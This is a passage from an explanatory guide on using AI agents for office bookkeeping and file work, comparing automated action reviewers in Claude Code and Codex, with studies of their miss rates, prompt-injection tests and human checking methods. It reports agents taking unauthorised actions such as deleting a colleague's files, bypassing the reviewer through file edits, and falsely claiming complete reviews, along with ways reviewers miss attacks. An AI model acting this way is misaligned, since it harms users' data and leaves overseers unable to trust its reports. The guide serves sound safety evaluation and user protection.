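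3. The reviewer gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the reviewer goes over the same information again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If it still blocks the call, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to permission prompts.

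Anthropic withholds Claude's explanations from the reviewer so that a persuasive but wrong justification can't sway it. Without them, the reviewer often can't tell what a tool call refers to. If Claude tries to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer has no way to tell whether Claude looked up that ID or made it up. Anthropic has since given the reviewer some extra facts, such as whether code is about to go to a public site.

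The reviewer has more than 20 rules against actions such as destroying data, weakening security, or changing shared resources that the agent didn't create. It should treat anything the user didn't ask for as unauthorised. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a programming project) shouldn't authorise Claude to delete a batch of them from a shared server. The reviewer should never approve sending secrets to an outside service, so a user who wants that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

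### How OpenAI's Auto-review works

Codex's reviewer model handles only requests to leave the sandbox, which the user would otherwise answer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says this changes who reviews the requests but doesn't give the agent new permissions.

1. Codex works inside the sandbox, where its actions need no approval.
2. When it needs to go further, for example to use the internet, it requests approval.
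3. The request goes to a separate agent instead of the user.
4. That agent considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely impact. It then approves or denies the request and gives a reason.
5. After a denial, Codex has to find a safer method or ask the user. Repeated denials stop the work.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 Codex actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer method after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have produced 720 prompts. The proportions vary with the task and the sandbox's settings.

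The two designs therefore screen different parts of an office job.

| Action | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, Auto-review with the default sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite a spreadsheet in the project folder with the editing tool | Not reviewed | Not reviewed |
| Delete files in the project folder with a typed command | Reviewed | Not reviewed |
| Change a file outside the project folder | Reviewed | Reviewed |
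| Upload a file to a website | Reviewed | Reviewed |

### What the developers measured

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and the reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real cases of overreach, and the reviewer let 17% (about nine) through. The quick check alone missed 6.6% of these cases but blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, so adding the second look reduces interruptions but lets more overreach through.

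In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. It might treat one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. In the firm's case, it might wrongly treat the owner's approval of one email to Harlow as covering the other 19.

OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overreach cases, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases in three categories, such as stealing secrets, but 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because they weren't serious enough to deny, though a file's owner might consider its loss more serious. OpenAI reports only percentages, not the number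 of cases.

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to spend two weeks testing auto mode with synthetic attacks. Apollo shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the reviewer. Apollo then tested it again on both the shared attacks and others it had withheld. Across both sets, the share of attacks that the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. On the withheld attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attacks. Apollo designed them to expose weaknesses, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work.

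For prompt injection, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios ten times each.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without permission checks | Attacks that succeeded with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack by themselves, so this test shows little about what auto mode adds. For Codex, the reviewer stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% may already be out of date.

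The 720 attempts are also weaker evidence than 720 independent tests would be, because they repeat 72 scenarios. With no successes in 72 independent scenarios, the true success rate on new scenarios of the same kind could be as high as about 4%. According to Crosley in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Rehberger reported attacks later in August that beat auto mode in three or four of five attempts.

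### Comparing sessions with and without the reviewer

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged all of these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. Serious harm meant at least 7 on a ten-point scale, where 7 was comparable to deleting rows from a company's live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

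These are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, so the comparison depends on how many harmless sessions were flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 24 of which ended in serious harm. If the safety systems caught every harmful session and flagged 381 sessions in total in manual mode and 1,000 in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe.

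The users and their tasks may also have differed between the two modes. People who work on live databases might choose manual approval because a mistake there would be serious, and their sessions would then contain more serious harm even if manual approval were safer. Anthropic reports that the gap held at every level of severity, but that doesn't rule out either explanation. A fairer test would assign the mode at random and count harm across all sessions.

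### The stress test with an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests for routine work on software systems. The agent had to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests varied in how vague they were, how many items they might cover and how much damage a mistake could do. An answer key listed what the agent was allowed to change in each case.

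Claude Code attempted 253 changes. A language model compared each one with the answer key. A person rechecked 50 of the model's judgments and agreed with 44.

| | All changes | Changes the reviewer saw | File edits it did not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | 142 | 91 | 51 |
| Unauthorised and allowed | 115 (81%) | 64 (70%) | 51 (100%) |
| Authorised | 111 | 69 | 42 |
| Authorised but blocked | 22 (20%) | 22 (32%) | 0 |

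Auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project folder, and these unscreened edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. Many occurred when the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, so it opened the file in which the simulated system listed them and removed the entries. The agent was using another available tool, not trying to avoid the reviewer.

The choice of tasks also raised the miss rate. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden items with similar names side by side, so their 81% is probably too high for ordinary work, and they warn that it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's figure could be too low for ordinary work. Its 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a reviewer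 to notice.

Even so, the results don't match the description of auto mode very well. The reviewer let through 17 of 22 unauthorised branch deletions, although Anthropic lists deleting branches after a vague request to clean them up as an example of what it should stop. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

### Limits the user never stated

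In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in November with newer versions of three products. They set up Codex to also send changes inside its sandbox for review, which it doesn't normally do.

| Product | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
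| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the reviewers blocked unauthorised actions significantly more often than authorised ones. Codex's reviewer blocked a slightly smaller share of unauthorised actions than of authorised ones.

The main reason was that the reviewers didn't know the rules. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a limit that wasn't in the user's request or in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of projects. The answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so, and the reviewer let the agent delete a colleague's.

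Whether the reviewer made a mistake there is debatable, since a careful human assistant might also have taken the request to cover everyone's files, or might have asked. But people do leave out limits like "only my files", and the colleague's files are gone whether or not the reviewer was at fault.

The researchers then added one sentence to each request, stating whose items the agent could change and where. They gave the reviewers the same actions again.

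| Product | Unauthorised actions allowed, before and after | Authorised actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The agents also behaved better with the added sentence. When they repeated all the tasks, none proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs. Qu and colleagues had found a much smaller effect from stating limits, but their scenarios contained many kinds of trap, whereas here the missing limit was nearly the whole problem. The added sentence also came from the answer key, and a real owner writing one would probably forget something.

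Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't reliably help. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but only because that model refused to answer whenever the quick check referred a call to it, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. The change also increased wrongly blocked actions in another set of tasks from 23 to 134 of 224.

With the limits stated, some of the remaining errors came from missing information. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, and a reviewer without access to the agent's earlier search results can't identify the job's owner. In a separate comparison of nine models, stating the limits cut misses from 58% to 9%, and also giving the reviewer the tools' output cut them to 2%. Providing the output without stating the limits didn't reduce misses overall.

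Codex's reviewer made a different kind of error. In one run with the limits stated, it approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually noting that the action was small or reversible. A product could avoid this by blocking any action that breaks a stated limit, even if the action seems minor.

### Showing the reviewer what a command does

A reviewer that reads only the text of a command may not know what the command will change. A script called "tidy" might sort files in one folder and delete the originals in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy. It then gives a reviewing model a short report of the changes, and keeps or discards the changes depending on the model's answer.

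Caper and auto mode were compared on 682 programming tasks that could easily lead to harm, and on 102 tasks in which a project's own tool damaged a file it should not have changed.

| Approval system | Harm in the 682 tasks | Harm in the 102 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% |

The researchers ran auto mode with models from other companies, so the figures don't measure Anthropic's product as customers use it. Auto mode and Caper can still be usefully compared, because both used the same agent and reviewing model. Caper wasn't simply stricter, since inside Claude Code it blocked the harmless version of a tool in 2.0% of cases.

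An office product could use the same method for files. For example, before an agent's clean-up command took effect, the product would show the reviewer that the command deletes 37 files, six of which have no duplicate. Like YoloFS, though, this method can't undo a sent email.

### Should a reviewer replace routine prompts?

The strongest practical argument for a reviewer is that it takes almost none of the user's time. In the earlier example of sorting 1,200 files, prompts cost $40 and saved $8.16. A reviewer that stopped only 19% of the harm, as in the stress test by Ji and colleagues, would save $11.40 of the $60 expected loss at almost no cost. Anthropic no longer charges most Claude Code subscribers for the extra computing the reviewer uses.

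In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the reviewing model's catch rate also stayed the same however long the session lasted. Many people who find prompts annoying switch off the checks altogether, so without a reviewing model, the agent's actions would often go unreviewed. Auto mode also suspends the broadest rules that users have written to avoid prompts, such as a rule allowing every Python program.

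Anthropic describes a case from its own offices that could happen in any business. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

One objection is that a reviewer offers no guarantee. In the study by Yang and colleagues, Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 unauthorised actions three times and let through 13, 10 and 16 of them. A fixed rule would have given the same answer each time. Trębacz and colleagues state that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security" and report that testers found cases where it wrongly approved commands. They warn that it can't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

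Anthropic describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

Users also have limited control over what the reviewer permits. Claude Code lets them edit the reviewer's rules and list the services they trust, but few office workers will do this. Fixed rules give firmer control. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a rule that forbids a tool in Claude Code applies in every mode.

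Willison accepts that a reviewer is better than constant prompts, but worries more about prompt injection than about accidents and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm if triggered wrongly. This seems right for the firm's job, because an agent that can't reach the payroll folder can't send its contents to anyone.

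### Where automated review is now the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the reviewer on 24 March as a preview for programmers on the Team plan. In August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode from version 2.1.283.

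On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. The change brought auto mode to people who had never used a programming agent. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* says that new Cowork tasks on Enterprise plans still start with manual approval, except in the Chrome side panel. On both Team and Enterprise plans, people who have already picked a mode keep it.

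OpenAI recommends starting with "Ask for approval" in the ChatGPT desktop app. To use Auto-review, the user has to enable it under Permissions in Settings > General and then select it from the menu. So someone who has never changed these settings probably has an automated reviewer in Claude but not in ChatGPT.

### What Cowork leaves unscreened

In Cowork, this mode is called "Automatically approve". Connector tools set to "Always allow" generally bypass it. On Team and Enterprise plans, an organisation-wide setting controls whether members can use "Always allow" for tools that make changes.

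Computer use also bypasses the permission checks that Anthropic applies to Cowork's other tools. If Claude enters the firm's bills through computer use, the owner shouldn't count on the reviewer to catch a mistake.

In "Skip all approvals", nothing checks Claude's actions. This setting is easy to confuse with "Automatically approve" because neither requires the user to approve every action.

It is unclear whether Cowork exempts edits in connected folders from review, as Claude Code does in a project folder. If it does, Claude could replace a year of supplier prices without review. Programmers can undo such an edit with Git, but most office folders have nothing similar unless the storage service keeps old versions.

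### Do the coding results apply to office work?

Nearly all this evidence comes from programming agents. Anthropic says that it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but that the published data come only from Claude Code.

The banking and Slack tasks in Yang and colleagues' study are the closest thing to an office test. They show only how often the reviewers blocked legitimate actions, which was about 12% of the time in Claude Code, 0.7% in Codex and 13% in Qwen Code. If the reviewer checked the firm's 300 bills and 20 emails, it would wrongly block about 38 of them at a 12% rate, and a product with Claude Code's limit of 20 blocks would return to permission prompts partway through. At the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured on its employees' work, the reviewer would wrongly block about one.

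The results probably carry over best to commands that delete or move files, since these are much the same in an office folder as in a programming project. They carry over less well to work in business accounts. If the agent enters 1,540 for an invoice of 1,450, a reviewer that works like Claude Code's sees the agent creating a bill, as the owner asked, but doesn't see the invoice. Even a reviewer with access to the invoice might approve the entry, because its task is to check whether the action is authorised and safe, not whether the amount is right.

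The finding about stated limits is the most useful one for an office, because anyone can act on it. The owner could add this to the request:

> Move and rename files only inside "Sorting". Don't delete or overwrite anything. Create bills only for invoices in "Invoices to enter", and don't change orders, supplier records or existing bills. Email only the addresses on our supplier list, once per invoice.

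The owner should type these limits into the chat, because a reviewer like Claude Code's receives the user's messages but not the contents of files the agent reads. Naming the suppliers and folders in full may also help, since a reviewer can't tell who "our usual suppliers" are without a list.

The owner could then reasonably let the reviewer approve the 1,200 moves, because the agent is working on copies, but should keep approving the 20 emails by hand.

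## Checking finished work and processed documents

An automated reviewer can approve every action in the firm's job without anyone having compared any entry with its invoice, so the owner still has to find out whether the entries are right. The agent enters a supplier, invoice number, date and amount for each of the 300 invoices, or 1,200 values in all. If it gets 99.25% of them right, it makes nine mistakes. If each mistake is in a different invoice, nine entries are wrong, and the 291 correct ones make the whole list look reliable.

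### Mistakes that look like finished work

Agents' wrong figures usually look plausible. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) describes a test of ten agents on scanned financial records. About three quarters of the failed attempts gave a wrong number, and more than a quarter of those numbers were only one digit off. Misread digits affected 7% of answers on clear scans and 56% on very blurry ones. The agents most often confused an 8 with a 6 or a 9.

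*ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that turn documents into structured data. The best one, Claude Code with Opus 5.5, got 61 of 100 documents entirely right. The researchers, whose company sells one of the other systems, tried to design documents that few or none of their trial systems could extract perfectly. Ordinary invoices should be much easier, but an agent may still make mistakes on the few with an odd layout.

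A correct figure can also end up in the wrong place. In *NumTrace* (2026), a test of agents that analyse company filings, at least 91.6% of the agents' claims passed a check of the number itself. In one type of filing, only 65% to 83% also tied the number to the right account or concept. At the firm, a similar error would be entering Harlow's £1,450 under another supplier.

Duplicate payments are another risk. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), paying twice was the main fault in 55 of 175 failed payment runs, although the three best models each completed 79 of 80 tasks without money errors. Accounting software can often spot a duplicate by its invoice number, but only if the agent has entered the number. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a system for matching invoices with expenses that at first failed to extract the invoice numbers from healthcare bills.

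In a spreadsheet, an agent may replace a formula with its current result. The total looks the same today, but it will no longer change when somebody corrects an invoice. Agents also write code that skips items. *Spreadsheet-RL* (2026) describes an agent that had to delete every column with a certain heading. Its code checked the columns from left to right and deleted each match immediately. When the code deletes column 4, the old column 5 becomes column 4, and the code moves on to the new column 5 without checking the old one.

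A spreadsheet's own checks may not reveal such faults. In *MBABench-2.0*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) had agents build financial spreadsheets from scratch, including some that would take an experienced person 33 hours. The most accurate agent got every answer right on only 59% of tasks of medium difficulty or above. Dozens of workbooks had a master check that could show "OK" while some of the checks it summarised were broken. One master check counted cells containing "FAIL" but not cells with an error message.

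Editing can change a document's meaning without changing its figures. In an example from *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), an AI editor reworded a measurement as "exactly 1.5 percent", although nobody had measured it more precisely.

### Reports of work that the agent did not do

An agent may report that a job is complete when it has skipped part of it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files, then compared the agents' final reports with records of what the agents had read. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared only in that file. The files were short enough for each model to read all of them at once.

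Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 409 of those runs, the agent falsely claimed its review was complete, and in another 213 it didn't mention the missing files. The best model, Claude Fable 5, covered every file in 47 of 100 runs. Anthropic has since released newer versions, which may do better.

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

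All the agents were programming tools, and three of the five tasks were code reviews. The other two involved documents, namely a software team's list of planned work and a set of mathematical proofs. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) covers only programming. In one case, an agent reported "All changes are in place" after a job that involved adding a dropdown menu, but two other controls on the same page still used plain text boxes. An office agent could likewise report that it had entered all 300 invoices after skipping four it couldn't open.

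### Documents that degrade over many edits

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how documents change when a model edits them repeatedly. They used real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes and music notation, and paired each with a set of reversible edits. In one example, the model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by expense category, then merges them back into one file in date order. The merged file should match the original ledger, so any difference in content is an error.

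The researchers chained ten of these round trips, 20 edits in total, and scored how closely the result matched the original. A score of 100 means nothing of substance changed.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

These were the three best of the 19 models tested. On average, all 19 lost 50 points. Each field has its own scoring formula, so a score of 75 doesn't mean that a quarter of the words are wrong. For recipes, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, so changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score more than rewording a tip does.

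The damage was mostly sudden. About 80% of the total loss came from round trips that each lowered the score by at least ten points, while many others left the document almost intact. A user who finds nothing wrong in the first few edits therefore can't assume that the later ones are fine. The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly altered it, which is harder to notice.

Scores fell further on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 59.9 on documents ten times as long. Splitting, merging and classifying, which are common in bookkeeping, were harder for models than local changes to the text. Giving four of the models tools for running code and editing files lowered their scores by another 6 points on average.

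The study was a stress test. In May 2026, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* explained that the researchers had used a simple agent, and that commercial products can reduce such damage with verification steps and specialised tools. The models tested are also no longer the latest, but some newer ones still lose content in a different kind of work. In *AVCodeEdit* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol and two smaller models made three rounds of edits to audio and video projects. Of the checks for preserved source material that passed at first, 88% to 92% still passed by the third round.

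For the firm, these results apply to documents that the agent rewrites, such as a price list it updates every week, and not to files it only moves. The owner should keep the original price list and compare each new version with it, because comparing only with last week's version would miss an error that was already there.

### Three studies of people checking an agent's results

People find some errors in finished work but miss many. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* covers three Microsoft Research studies of an agent that searches the web and fills in forms. Each study had 12 participants from a large technology company, all with some experience of agents.

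Many of the errors in the first study were small. Ten of the twelve attempts to compare the cost of aquarium passes failed. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the right answer. Another participant believed the agent's log, which recorded that it had added three items to a restaurant order, although the basket contained two.

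The second study compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done:

- **Flowchart** showed the agent's main steps in order.
- **Citation** gave the answer and a short explanation, with links to screenshots.
- **Specification** listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, whether the agent had met them, and the assumptions it had made.

Participants judged three results with each design, two of them wrong.

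| Design | Accuracy on wrong results | Accuracy on right results | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. That may explain why the flowchart did worst, since it drew attention to the process. However, each design came with different tasks, so some of the gap may be due to task difficulty.

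For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the agent's full log and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged four results with this interface and four with an ordinary log. Half the results were wrong.

| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when participants found an error | 271 s | 230 s |
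| Confidence when they missed one (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy was two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each interface, so the two extra correct answers came from judging results that were right. Participants found errors faster with the new interface, though the sample was too small to be sure of that effect. The new interface also made them more confident in the wrong results they accepted. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside requirements contributed to this confidence. The agent's own reasoning determined the ticks, so requirements it had wrongly judged to be met got them too.

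Watching each step may not help much. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, 16 people used a spreadsheet agent that paused after each step and one that delivered a finished sheet. They noticed slightly more problems with the first (2.1 per session, compared with 1.8) and explained the agent's work better, but they met only about half the task's requirements with either agent.

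### Confidence and silent defects

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. They checked less when they were rushed, when little was at stake, or when the AI had done well so far. Some did this deliberately, and others realised only later that they had been checking less. One began checking again after the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

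The researchers then gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. The code was correct for two tasks. For another two it had a visible failure, with the required tests failing and a comment explaining the problem. For the last two it had a silent defect that the tests didn't detect.

Participants readily identified the visible failures, as expected, since they couldn't move on until the tests passed. They fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

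Most participants did check the code. The table shows how far they got in the 71 tasks.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without such a targeted check. In 23 tasks, they made only general checks, such as rerunning the example they had received or asking the agent to look over its work. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a gym's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

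A recent failure may briefly make people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people.

Some of these findings are specific to programming. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, and participants had to read code or invent test cases to find a defect. A bookkeeper has the easier task of comparing an entry with the invoice. Still, the study suggests that the owner should decide what could be wrong before looking, since glancing down a list of 300 entries is also a general check.

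### A check that does not rely on the agent's account

The owner can check the firm's job in five steps, the first of which has to happen before the agent starts.

1. **List the files and their hashes.** A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Renaming or moving a file doesn't change its hash, while changing even one character in its contents almost certainly does. Windows and macOS both have commands for this. A chatbot can supply the command, but the owner should run it and keep the list where the agent can't write.
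2. **Compare the lists afterwards.** The agent was supposed only to move and rename the 1,200 files, so every hash should appear as many times as before. If the agent overwrote one Harlow invoice and added an index of its own, the folder would still contain 1,200 files, but one hash would be missing. This comparison doesn't show whether a file is in the right folder.
3. **Reconcile the invoices with the accounts.** The owner checks that the agent created 300 bills and compares the totals with figures from outside the agent's work, ideally the suppliers' own statements. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), some agents checked amounts that customers owed against the client's own cash report when they should have used a bank statement. Comparing the accounts with a spreadsheet the agent made would be a similar mistake.
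4. **Inspect the exceptions.** These include bills with a missing number or date, repeated invoice numbers, new suppliers, unusually large amounts and blurry scans. In a spreadsheet, the owner can change one input in a spare copy and see whether the total changes. If it doesn't, the formula has probably gone. Entering a deliberate error also shows whether an "OK" check works.
5. **Sample the rest.** The owner picks invoices at random and compares every field with the entry.

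A second agent is not a fully independent checker, because it can make the same mistakes as the first. When an agent gave a wrong number in *TreasuryQA Bench*, another agent had given the same number 62% of the time. On 20 tasks the most common answer was wrong, so a majority vote would have confirmed the error.

### What matching totals catch and miss

Totals can find mistakes anywhere among the 300 bills, but only some kinds of mistake.

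| Mistake | Number of bills | Overall total | Total for each supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped an invoice | Catches | Catches | Catches |
| Entered an invoice twice | Catches | Catches | Catches |
| Skipped one and entered another twice | Misses | Catches unless the amounts are equal | Catches unless supplier and amount are the same |
| Entered 1,540 for 1,450 | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| Entered one bill £90 too high and another £90 too low | Misses | Misses | Catches if the suppliers differ |
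| Entered a bill under the wrong supplier | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| Entered a wrong date or expense category | Misses | Misses | Misses |

The difference here is 90, which may mean that two neighbouring digits were swapped, since that always changes a number by a multiple of 9. Other errors can produce a multiple of 9 by chance, so a swap is only the first thing to check for.

Checking each supplier's total is worth the extra work because it catches more errors and narrows the search for them. If only Harlow's total is wrong, the owner has a few invoices to reread instead of 300. For suppliers that don't send statements, the owner has to add up the invoices by hand or rely on the sample.

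### How much a sample of 30 can find

Suppose nine of the 300 entries are wrong and the owner checks 30 at random. The chance that the first one is right is 291 out of 300. If it is, the chance that the second is also right is 290 out of 299, and so on for all 30:

P(no wrong entry) = 291/300 × 290/299 × … × 262/271 ≈ 0.38

The chance of finding at least one wrong entry is therefore 1 − 0.38, or about 62%. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

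| Wrong entries among 300 | Check 30 | Check 60 | Check 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| 3 | 27% | 49% | 71% |
| 9 | 62% | 87% | 98% |

The 62% figure assumes that the owner recognises every wrong entry in the sample. If they miss one in five, it falls to about 53%. The sample also has to be random, because the first 30 invoices may all come from the same few suppliers.

The owner should draw the sample from the invoices and then look for the matching entries, because a sample drawn from the entries can't reveal a skipped invoice. An entry with no invoice behind it should show up in the number of bills or the supplier totals.

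A random sample of 30 will contain, on average, 0.9 of the nine wrong entries, so checking it won't reliably correct the accounts. It mainly helps the owner decide whether to check the other 270. Even a sample with no errors is limited evidence, because if 27 of the 300 entries were wrong, a random 30 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time.

The totals and the sample work best together. Suppose the nine mistakes are four wrong amounts, two wrong suppliers and three wrong dates. Supplier totals should lead the owner to the wrong amounts and suppliers, unless some of those errors cancel out. The totals won't reveal the wrong dates, and a sample of 30 has only a 27% chance of including at least one of them. Sorting the bills by date might expose them faster if, for example, the agent typed 2062 instead of 2026.

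If each invoice takes a minute to check and the checker's time costs $40 an hour, checking a sample of 30 costs $20 and checking all 300 costs $200. If the sample contains an error, the owner should look for its cause before correcting it. A reversed day and month, for example, may recur on every invoice from the same supplier, so the owner can check those first. If there is no obvious pattern, the owner needs to check the remaining 270 too.

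## Undoing mistakes

The owner of the four-person firm can correct a wrong entry or restore a missing file only if the correct version still exists, which depends mostly on what they did before the agent started.

### Before the agent starts

1. Make a restore point that the agent can't alter, such as a copy on an unplugged external disk. For the accounts, the owner can export the lists of bills, orders and suppliers. The accounting software may not be able to load an export back in, but the export shows what the records used to contain.
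2. Keep a log of every move, with each file's old and new location. The owner can build one without relying on the agent. The list of hashes made for checking the finished work also records where each file was, so matching the hashes before and after the job shows where each file went.
3. Use versioned storage for documents the agent will edit. It keeps the earlier contents when someone saves over a file. The owner should check that old versions really do appear for a file in that folder.
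4. Restore something as a test. The owner picks a few files, restores them to a new folder, opens them and compares their hashes with the originals. This can reveal a forgotten password or a backup that stopped running in March.

The common kinds of restore point cover different accidents.

| Restore point | What it brings back | What it misses | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycle bin | Files deleted through the desktop or an online service | Overwritten contents, and most files deleted by typed commands | Online, often 30 days; on a computer, until someone empties it or it fills up |
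| Version history | Earlier contents of a file that someone saved over | Files stored outside that service | Often 30 days or a fixed number of versions |
| Snapshot | A whole folder or disk as it was at one moment | Everything, if the disk fails or the agent can delete snapshots | Hours to weeks, depending on free space |
| Separate backup | Whatever the owner copied | Work done since the last copy | As long as the owner keeps it |

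These periods vary with the service and the plan, so the owner should look them up before the job. Google Drive normally deletes files after 30 days in the trash, while SharePoint, Microsoft's shared storage for companies, keeps deleted files for 93 days. Davidov's photographs survived because iCloud still had them, and Baude's lecture notes were restored from Dropbox. If nobody notices a wrong figure until the annual accounts, most of these periods will have ended, so the firm should keep its separate backup at least until those accounts have been checked.

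### What to do first

If the agent has sent money, the owner should first stop the agent and phone the bank. In other cases, following the steps in this order protects the copies and records that later steps need.

1. Stop the agent and pause its scheduled tasks. The owner should keep the chat, because it may contain a record of the tool calls.
2. Cut its access by disconnecting the mailbox, storage and accounts at the services themselves. Another session could otherwise carry on with the same job.
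3. Pause syncing on every computer that shares the folder. If a colleague's laptop was switched off at the time, it may still hold good copies, so someone should copy them elsewhere before it goes back online.
4. Avoid writing to the affected disk if it held the only copy of a file. Deleting a file usually removes only the disk's record of where the contents are, and the contents stay there until something overwrites them. Even installing recovery software could do that. Many solid-state drives clear the space soon afterwards anyway, so this kind of recovery often fails.
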